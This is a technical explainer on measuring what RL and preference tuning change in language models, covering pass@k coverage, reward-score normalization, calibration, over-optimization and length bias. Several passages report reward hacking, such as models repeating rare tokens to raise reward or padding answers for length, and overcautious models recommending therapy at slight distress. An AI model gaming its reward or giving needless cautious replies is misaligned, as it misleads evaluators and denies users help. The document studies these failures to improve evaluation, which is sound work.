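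Estimating pass@k takes at least $k$ answers per prompt, and preferably several times as many, because with exactly $k$ answers each prompt's estimate is either 0 or 1. Small test sets add more noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can solve, partly because pass@64 for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.667 to 0.633 while pass@1 rose by 2.1 points. On a test of 30 problems, a drop of that size would be equivalent to solving one fewer problem.

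### Which answers gained probability

Sharpening the distribution of final answers always increases the share of the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. Squaring and renormalizing the shares of 50%, 30% and 20% from the earlier temperature example gives 66%, 24% and 11%. If the most common answer is wrong and the second is correct, this kind of sharpening lowers the correct answer's share from 30% to 24%, so it can't explain a rise to 60%.

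The pattern is less strict when sharpening acts on whole responses. Suppose seven different texts, each with a probability of 10%, lead to the correct answer, and one text with a probability of 30% leads to a wrong answer. Squaring the texts' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the wrong answer's share from 30% to 56%. The most common final answer changes from correct to wrong, although the model has only become more confident in the text that was already most likely.

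Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, ran the test on final answers. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on math problems with reinforcement learning and drew 64 answers per held-out problem from the original model. Using the first 32, they selected 121 problems where the model's most common answer was wrong but the correct one also appeared. They then compared the models on the remaining samples, since reusing the first 32 would make the original model's bad luck look like improvement from training. On these problems, training raised the success rate by 49.9 points and cut the share of answers matching the original model's most common wrong answer from 28% to 11%.

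Another model in the same study was trained to reproduce the original model's most common answer, right or wrong. After 100 steps, its pass@1 was still 16.9 points above the original's, but its pass@32 was 4.9 points below. The average entropy of its next-token probabilities had fallen by only 0.015 nats, so a log of token entropy would not have shown the narrowing. The model trained on correct answers kept 32.2 of its 32.5 points of improvement when its temperature was raised until its entropy at least matched the original's, so a simple change in confidence was a poor explanation for its gain.

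A model's answer at temperature zero can change without the model gaining a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature zero before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Training changed the temperature-zero answers to these problems by making correct solutions the model could already produce more likely.

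### Coverage before and after post-training

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models, which had received only pretraining, with their released post-trained versions. The models came from four families and had 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three agent benchmarks: WebShop, which simulates an online store, and BFCL and ACEBench, which test tool use.

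On WebShop, post-training pushed the tasks for gemma-4-31B toward two extremes:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Whether a task counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. A task with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and being counted in that row. Even so, pass@128 fell from 87.6% to 56.0%.

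To put the change into one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from retries:

$$S(K)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(\text{pass@}K-\text{pass@}k\big)}{(K-1)\,(1-\text{pass@}1)}.$$

The numerator equals the expected number of failed attempts before the first success, with tasks unsolved after $K$ attempts counting as zero. The *sharpening tax* is $S(K)$ for the base model minus $S(K)$ for the post-trained one. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Fewer attempts also work for ranking models, since the tax at 8 attempts on half of the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the tax at 32 attempts on the other half.

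A positive tax doesn't show that coverage fell. If a base model solves every task with probability 0.5 and a tuned model with probability 0.8, the tuned model has the higher pass@k at every $k$. Yet $S(128)$ is about 0.016 for the base model and 0.010 for the tuned one, so the tax is positive. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines lost coverage with faster success, and separating the two requires the pass@k curves.

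The models also used different scaffolds, the software that presents tools to a model and reads its commands. Base models got a plain-text scaffold with a forgiving parser, while post-trained models used each benchmark's default interface. For gemma-4-31B on WebShop, this choice determines which model has the higher pass@32:

| Scaffold for both models | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Default interface | 38.8% | 52.0% |
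| Plain-text scaffold | 78.4% | 54.4% |

Neither row compares the models on equal terms, because a base model has no chat format of its own and the plain-text scaffold lacks the format that the post-trained model learned. If each model gets the scaffold on which it covers more, the base model still leads by 24 points, so the loss in this example is probably real. But not every comparison shows a loss. Across the eight pairs in the scaffold comparison, with each model in its assigned scaffold, post-trained models had a higher average pass@32 than base models, with 61.9% against 49.1% on BFCL and 51.8% against 49.2% on WebShop.

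A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem by training one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two games. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, reinforcement learning with PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% and lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. On FrozenLake, a navigation game, pass@1 rose from 26.3% to 63.7% and pass@128 fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. These averages over five runs are the paper's better evidence that training itself can reduce coverage. Sampling at a higher temperature on hard prompts during training avoided part of the loss on Sokoban, giving a pass@128 of 69.7% and a pass@1 of 61.1%.

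### Evidence that reinforcement learning does more

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested whether sharpening alone could produce the gains. It used the same reinforcement-learning procedure with two rewards. One was the correctness of the final answer, and the other was the response's log-probability under the original model, which rewards only sharpening.

Sharpening worked for a while and then often collapsed. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Math-500, accuracy peaked at 63.5% and ended at 19.6%. Shorter responses tend to have higher total probability, so the reward favored brevity over correctness. Training with a correctness reward ended at 66.9%. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, the correctness reward beat every form of sharpening. This is good evidence that a correctness reward adds information the model's own confidence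 lacks. But Mittal and colleagues measured only pass@1, so their results don't show whether coverage grew.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage in a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, with reinforcement learning applied to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. When SFT on worked solutions came first, it raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered pass@32 slightly.

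Bansal and colleagues conclude that direct reinforcement learning expands the model's distribution and that sharpening comes from the earlier SFT stage. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because pass@32 can rise sharply on problems the model could already solve occasionally. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.5% to 5%, for example, pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%. The base checkpoints also got eight worked examples in the prompt while the tuned models got none, and for some early checkpoints the paper reports only the runs in which the model learned something. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder math problems until the researchers added more math to the pretraining data.

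### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompt format. Lin and colleagues trained their model with a template that inserts an empty thinking block, which suppresses the reasoning it would otherwise write. They then tested it on 250 hard problems with this template and with the normal thinking template:

| Template | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|
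| Thinking suppressed | 25.8% → 62.9% | 89.6% → 92.8% |
| Thinking enabled | 61.4% → 68.6% | 92.8% → 93.2% |

Most of the apparent gain disappears when the original model is also allowed to think. The same happened on 50 especially hard problems, where a judge model checked the reasoning. With thinking suppressed, the share of problems with at least one valid solution in 192 samples rose from 16% to 52% after training, but the original model reached 50% with thinking enabled. An evaluator can therefore mistake a switch to thinking mode for an ability to solve new problems. However, the runs with thinking enabled also had a longer token limit, and the evidence comes from one training run of a small model.

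The starting model also matters. A weak model has little coverage to lose, and on many problems a small gain in its success rate raises pass@32. This fits the early checkpoints of Bansal and colleagues, as well as Oh and colleagues' results for Gemma 4 on WebShop. There, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, but the 4-billion-parameter base model had not done so after 128. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suits the task. It notes that ProRL, which used unusually long training, extended coverage on some tasks and plateaued on others.

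The most direct explanation concerns how often training encounters a success. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player must switch to another. By editing the training games, they controlled how often the model tried the switch before reinforcement learning. Because GRPO scores the attempts in a group against one another, it can reinforce the switch only in groups where some attempt makes the switch and wins. If $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt in group $i$ does so, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number of useful groups is

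$$\sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big].$$

A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch with about 35 useful groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. When switches appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned them on the normal budget, and training made them rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned them. The same algorithm therefore either sharpened existing behavior or taught a rare behavior, depending on how many successes occurred during training.

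The threshold of 35 useful groups is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. However, a developer can make the same count before training. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each group contains eight attempts, it takes about 4,400 groups to get 35 useful ones.

In theory, a correctness reward shouldn't reduce coverage at all. For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimum of the RLHF objective changes a prompt's success rate from $p$ to $p^*$, where

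$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, a success rate of 1% rises to 7%, and one of 50% rises to 88%. No prompt's success rate falls, so pass@k can't fall at any $k$. If it does fall, training must have departed from this ideal, for example because it used too few samples or because updates on one prompt lowered the success rate on another.

Ordinary training also gives little weight to hard prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary training maximizes only average pass@1, while maximizing the log of the success rate would follow the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, weighted by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A prompt with a 1% success rate would then get 100 times the weight it has in ordinary training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that training for pass@k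 is equivalent to multiplying each prompt's reward by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is now the success rate at the pass@k optimum. For $k=4$, this factor is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at 90%. The paper also derives a version of DPO that divides $\beta$ by this factor, which keeps the model close to the reference model on prompts it already handles well.

### What carries over to preference and safety tuning

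Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a checkable answer, and coverage is less informative without one. A chat model can usually both refuse a harmful request and comply with it, so finding one refusal among 128 samples shows little. For safety, the useful measure is the chance of at least one *unsafe* answer in $k$ attempts, which is 1 minus pass^k when a safe answer counts as a success. Sharpening that concentrates probability on safe answers lowers that chance, so it can be what the developer wants.

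Sharpening can also worsen behavior on some prompts while the average improves. Suppose a model refuses 90 harmful requests with probability 0.7 and 10 others with probability 0.4. Squaring and renormalizing each request's refusal and compliance probabilities raises the average refusal rate from 67% to 79%, but compliance on the ten other requests rises from 60% to 69%. The average alone would not show this, but with enough samples, a list of the prompts whose failure rate rose would include all ten.

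In preference tuning, most answers are better or worse by degrees, and Oh and colleagues note that their metric doesn't extend directly to such open-ended text. An evaluator could count every answer above some reward-model score as a success, but the highest-scoring of many samples may be the one the reward model overrates most. The count of useful groups doesn't transfer to DPO on a fixed dataset either. DPO can train on a refusal written by another model that the tuned model would almost never have sampled, so a behavior's rarity in the reference model limits DPO differently. Training on a pair with such a refusal may still not change what the model writes, for example because of likelihood displacement, so an evaluator needs to check fresh samples.

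## Putting reward-model scores on a scale that can be compared

In preference tuning, the cheapest grader for fresh samples is usually a reward model, which can score thousands of answers from the reference model and the tuned model. But a rise in the average score from 1.3 to 2.5 could be a large improvement, a trivial one or none at all, because these scores have no fixed unit or zero.

### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

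Adding a constant to every score does not change any Bradley-Terry prediction. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that scores under different prompts need not share a common scale. For example, the worst answer to one prompt and the best answer to another can both score 3.

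Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, found large differences in reward-model scores between tasks while training the chat model ChatGLM. Such differences distort the average score in a training log whenever the mix of prompts changes. Suppose answers to coding prompts average −3 and answers to creative-writing prompts average +2. If the share of creative-writing prompts rises from 50% to 70% between two batches, the average score rises from −0.5 to +0.5 even though the model has not changed.

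The unit is only slightly better defined. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that this assumes the difference between annotators' errors in judging the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a standard normal distribution instead, 88% corresponds to a gap of about 1.2.

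Training choices also change the unit of the scores. Hou and colleagues added a penalty of $r(x,y_w)^2+r(x,y_l)^2$ to keep scores from fluctuating during reward-model training. If a pair's scores have average $a$ and gap $d$, the penalty equals $2a^2+d^2/2$. This steadies the zero point by pulling the average toward zero, but it also narrows the gap. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically but give gains of 0.5 and 5 for the same run.

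### Five normalizations

All five methods below start from the reference model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Twenty answers per prompt, sampled at the deployment temperature, is a reasonable number. Let $y_j$ be one of the reference answers to prompt $x$, and let $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward-model scores of those answers.

| Normalization | Formula for an answer $y$ | Use | Weakness |
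|---|---|---|---|
| Centered score | $r(x,y)-\mu(x)$ | Removes each prompt's arbitrary zero | Keeps the reward model's own unit |
| Standardized score | $\dfrac{r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{s(x)}$ | Compares reward models with different units | Explodes when the reference answers are nearly alike |
| Predicted win probability | Average over $j$ of $\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_j)\big)$ | Makes a prediction that human choices can test | Accurate only if the reward model is calibrated |
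| Percentile | Share of reference answers with a lower score | Stays the same under any increasing transformation | Stops rising once an answer beats every reference answer |
| Squashed score | $\tanh\dfrac{r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{s(x)}$ | Limits the influence of extreme scores | Hides large gains and large losses |

On a fixed set of prompts, centering doesn't change the average gain, because each prompt's constant cancels anyway. Centering matters when the prompt mix varies or when comparing individual prompts. Hou and colleagues use a low-compute version for training, subtracting the score of a single reference answer generated in advance. A single answer is a noisy baseline for measurement, and averaging the scores of 20 answers cuts the noise to less than a quarter.

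Standardizing inflates gains on prompts where the reference model nearly always gives the same answer, as it may with refusals. If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a gain of 0.2 becomes four standard deviations. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) avoids this by dividing every prompt's gain by one fixed standard deviation, although prompts with widely varying scores then count for more. A low sampling temperature also usually narrows the spread of reference scores, which makes the same gain look larger.

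The average percentile of the tuned model's answers is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the tuned model's answer higher, with ties counting half. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes evaluating reward models in a similar way, by how often they rank a pair of answers differently from the true reward. The drawback of this approach is that a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5.

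Sun, Shen and Ton note that any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough to pick the best response. However, such a transformation can change which model has the higher average. Suppose model A gains 1 point on every prompt, while model B gains 12 points on one prompt in ten and nothing elsewhere. B has the higher average gain, 1.2 against 1.0. With $s(x)=1$, squashing reverses the order, giving A an average of 0.76 and B 0.10. Squashing is also risky for safety work, because the squashed score barely changes when an answer falls from 4 to 8 standard deviations below the reference mean.

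### Freezing the statistics before training

The developers have to fix the prompts, the reward model, the sampling settings and the values of $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ before the first training step, and keep them fixed throughout training. If they retrain the reward model partway through, they need to rescore the old reference answers with the new version and recompute $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$.

If the baseline subtracted from reward scores rises as the model improves, the normalized scores can hide the improvement. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) describes unpredictable fluctuations in the scale of rewards during PPO training and tests normalizing scores with a moving average as one remedy. Whatever this does for stability, it makes the scores a poor way to track progress. Suppose the true score climbs by 0.01 per step and the trainer subtracts the average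 of the last 100 steps. The normalized reward stays at about 0.5, even though the model gains 10 points over 1,000 steps.

GRPO removes progress completely, because it standardizes rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

After normalization within a prompt, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the same prompt later earns 11, 12 and 13, the normalized values are the same, because normalization makes the average zero at every step. Demir and colleagues explain that this suits training because the algorithm never has to compare scores between prompts. But it also means that a plot of the normalized values can't show whether the model improved. Evaluators can check for improvement by computing raw rewards on fixed prompts and comparing them with the frozen reference statistics.

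### A large average gain from a few prompts

Even with frozen statistics, an average can mislead. Consider two runs that both raise the mean centered score by 1.2. In one, every prompt gains 1.2. In the other, one prompt in ten gains 12 and the rest stay the same. If scores vary little within each prompt, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(1.2)=77\%$ for the even gain. For the concentrated gain it is

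$$0.9\times 50\%+0.1\times 100\%=55\%.$$

Converting the average gain into a win rate gives 77% for both runs. Averaging the win probabilities of individual pairs distinguishes the runs, as do the median gain (1.2 in one run, zero in the other) and the share of prompts that improved.

When a prompt gains 12 points, it is worth reading the answers. The gain could be a real improvement, for instance if the reference model produced gibberish on that prompt, or it could come from a quirk of the scorer. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare tokens because doing so happened to raise the reward.

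### Checking the scale against people

The prediction that a score gap of 2 means an 88% win rate can be checked against people's actual choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested such predictions on held-out comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They grouped pairs by score gap and plotted how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

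A rougher check uses only existing labeled pairs. If a reward model is calibrated, its average $\sigma(|\text{gap}|)$ should equal its accuracy on those pairs. Hou and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on 65% of test pairs. A calibrated model with that accuracy would typically have gaps of around 0.6, so routine gaps of 2 or 3 would be a sign of serious overconfidence.

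Good calibration on the reward model's own test data doesn't guarantee that it holds for the tuned model's answers. To test that, an evaluator can draw one answer per prompt from each model, sort the pairs by score gap and ask people which answer is better without telling them which model wrote it. Here is an invented result with 200 comparisons per row, where the gap is the tuned model's score minus the reference model's:

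| Average score gap | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Prediction after halving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 88% |

The standard error of each observed rate is between 3 and 4 percentage points. The top two rows suggest that the reward model's unit is half the size it should be. Rescaling can fix that, but it can't fix the bottom row, because between gaps of 2 and 4 the reward model's score keeps rising while people no longer notice any improvement.

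The usual correction is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to the observed choices:

$$P(\text{tuned answer wins})=\sigma(a\times\text{gap}+b).$$

Here $a$ corrects the unit. With the gap defined this way, $b$ sets the tuned model's win rate when both answers have the same score. If $b$ is clearly negative, people like the tuned model's answers less than equally scored reference answers, so the reward model overrates the tuned model's answers. *WildReward* (2026) applies Platt scaling to its own reward model's score gaps on RM-Bench and reports a calibration error below 3%. That result is for benchmark pairs, so a developer would have to refit $a$ and $b$ on answers from the model being tuned.

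The evaluator should also repeat the comparison at different score levels. Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy fell when both answers had high scores, partly because two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Good answers may also be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. Since training moves a model toward high-scoring answers, a check on average answers overestimates the reward model's accuracy.

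Calibration also varies by task. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) turned reward models' scores for four candidate answers into probabilities and compared these with the labels in the benchmark RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the link was weakest for math and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that one small error can ruin an answer in those tasks. Because the test used benchmark labels, it didn't measure how well the scores predict human win rates.

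The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so the rule for handling them should be set before anyone looks at the data. In Hou and colleagues' human evaluation, the PPO-trained model won 30% of comparisons, lost 15%, and tied 55%. Counting ties as half a win gives a win rate of 57.5%, equivalent to a score gap of 0.30. Leaving them out gives 67%, equivalent to 0.69. The same reward model could therefore look well calibrated or badly miscalibrated depending on the rule.

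When human judges are too expensive, an independent automated judge can replace them if its judgments have first been checked against theirs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) made this check for two versions of Google's Gemma on 900 prompts and found that fine-tuning the judge brought its predicted win rate closer to the human win rate. The judge was a Qwen model, chosen to avoid bias toward answers from its own model family.

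### When the score rises and quality stalls

*Over-optimization* means that the score a model trains against keeps rising while the quality that score is meant to measure stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized model earns higher scores on new prompts too, so testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem.

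Some loss is unavoidable even without any exploitation. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then selecting answers with high scores also selects lucky noise. The expected true gain is

$$\text{true gain}=\text{score gain}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise variance in a reward model's scores is half the variance in true quality, a score gain of 3 corresponds to an average quality gain of 2. Rescaling the scores would correct this, because true quality still rises in proportion to the score. If quality falls as the score rises, there must be another cause, such as answers unlike any the reward model was trained on.

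Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured that cause in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They compared answers written during training with answers from the initial model. The reward model used for training agreed with a stronger reward model on which answer was better in 76% of pairs when the answers contained only tokens that its training data made plausible in context, and in 58% when they didn't. The share of answers with implausible tokens grew during training.

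Comparing the tuned model's scores with those in the reward model's training data can give an early warning. Bai and colleagues found that their model's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training-data scores, while its helpfulness scores were still well within their range. Earlier in the project, many models had given the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy at the slightest sign of distress. The researchers attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

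Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the classic measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of people and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and GPT-3 models then trained against the smaller ones. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed

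$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here is not the KL penalty). The curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak gain is 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20, and the whole gain is gone by 148. The scores of the smaller reward models kept rising as the gold score fell. Larger reward models and more data postponed the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, so doing without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

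Lambert writes that a stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance from the reference model. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on that distance, and the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on their settings, but the result is a reason not to treat a penalty as proof that the score is still trustworthy.

Aouad and colleagues revised the picture in 2026 by adding the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

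$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Beyond $K\approx\log M$, more optimization brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. For 300,000 comparisons, that limit is about 12.6 nats, or less if many of the comparisons say nothing about the prompt at hand.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Peak gains clearly grew much more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$, but the exact form is less certain. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gains and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The researchers selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train a model against the reward. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence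 than selecting the best of several samples, so the 12.6 nats can't be used as the KL limit for a PPO run.

The proof gives a check for any training log. If standardized scores follow a normal distribution among reference answers, their average can rise by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats per response. A gain of 3 standard deviations therefore requires at least 4.5 nats. If a log shows that gain at 1 nat, the likely causes are a bug, statistics that weren't frozen, or scores with heavy tails.

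### What normalization and a second reward model cannot repair

Normalization fixes the units of a score but does not correct a reward model that rewards the wrong thing. None of the five methods can reverse the ranking of two answers to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the better answer to a question about US presidential elections admits ignorance, and the worse one is a confident account with subtle errors. Their reward models scored the confident account much higher, and it would still score higher after centering, standardizing or conversion to a percentile.

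The same limit applies to bias that depends on the prompt. Demir and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Centering removes a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives, but it doesn't correct for a description that changes which answer scores highest.

A second reward model can expose some of these errors. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the language model against only one of them. The two scores agreed at first but later diverged, with the unused reward model giving the lower score. In the example Lambert reproduces, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust.

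Scores from the reward model used in training and from a second reward model need to be compared on frozen reference scales, since otherwise a gap between them may only reflect different units. On those scales, the shape of the curves is more informative than the distance between them. If the training reward model's standardized gains are 1, 2, 3 and the second model's are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, the two may differ only in how much noise their scores contain. If the second model's gains are instead 0.8, 1.2, 1.1, the later gains on the training reward model are probably specific to that model.

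Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because reward models trained on halves of one dataset learn from the same annotators and instructions and are likely to share a bias toward confident or long answers. Dai and colleagues warn that even all the models in an ensemble may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses. A second model trained from a different base model on labels from different annotators shares fewer of these errors. If both scores still rise together, 200 blind human comparisons of recent answers are more informative than a third reward model's scores.

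## Removing the effect of length and style

People and reward models both tend to favor long answers, so human comparisons can't show whether a run made answers better or only longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) also lists formatting and an authoritative tone among the surface features that training amplifies when scorers reward them. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate how much of a gain would remain if the tuned model's answers had the same length and style as the reference model's.

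### Comparing answers within length bins

In the best-known measurement, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT contains questions that call for long answers, with human preference labels. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels based on upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both replies and was told to make one of them worse.

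The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards of the SFT model and the PPO model within each bin. The gain that remains is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_{\text{tuned},b}-\bar r_{\text{ref},b}\big),$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ from both models together, $N$ is the total, and $\bar r$ is an average reward. Suppose the reference model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 1.0 and 20 long ones with 2.0. The tuned model writes 30 short answers with 1.1 and 70 long ones with 2.3. The overall average rises from 1.20 to 1.94, a gain of 0.74. The gain within bins is $0.55\times0.1+0.45\times0.3=0.19$, or 26% of the total. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

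| Setting | Average tokens, before → after | Reward gain | Share left within bins | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is based on little data, because few answers from the two models had similar lengths. With the stronger KL penalty, answers averaged only 120 tokens, so the 15.1% is more reliable, though the total gain in that run was just 0.20. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, which left less room to gain by writing more.

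Another weakness of binning is that it compares answers to different prompts. A reference model may write long answers only to questions that need them, while the tuned model writes them for every question. Centering each prompt's scores before binning partly fixes this.

### A comparison model trained on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on answer length. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens and a target length $L$, the reward was $1-|\ell/L-1|$, which is highest when $\ell = L$. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per setting. The table gives win rates, with average answer length in tokens in parentheses.

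| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the top two rows are indistinguishable. Rewarding length alone reproduced essentially all of the improvement over SFT that the annotators could detect.

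The bottom row complicates the conclusion that the improvement came entirely from length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length reward did, but little or no gain in win rate. Training on the length reward must have changed something else. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so favored more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers on these two datasets were even longer, at 167 and 163 tokens, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

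A length-only model is therefore more useful as an opponent than as a measurement of length's effect. If the tuned model beats it head to head at a similar average length, the reward model has produced a change that rewarding length alone does not. Equal win rates against a third model, as in the table, don't guarantee that the two would tie against each other. The reference model with an added instruction to answer in detail can also serve as the opponent, and it needs no extra training.

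The length bias in these experiments began in the preference data and grew in the reward model. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the labels on 56% to 63% of pairs, only somewhat better than guessing. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the data by length helped on Stack, where the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length.

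### Regressing the score on length and formatting

A regression uses every pair of answers and can handle several style features at once. For each prompt $i$, the evaluator subtracts the reference answer's score, length and formatting from the tuned answer's and fits

$$\Delta r_i=\delta+b\,\Delta L_i+c\,\Delta F_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

$\Delta r_i$ is the difference in score, $\Delta L_i$ is the difference in length in hundreds of tokens, $\Delta F_i$ is the difference in the number of headings and bullet points, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The intercept $\delta$ is the predicted gain when both answers have the same length and formatting.

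Suppose the score rises by 1.2 on average, while answers become 150 tokens longer and gain four bullet points. If the fit gives $b=0.4$ and $c=0.05$, then

$$\delta=1.2-0.4\times1.5-0.05\times4=0.4,$$

so a third of the gain remains after adjustment.

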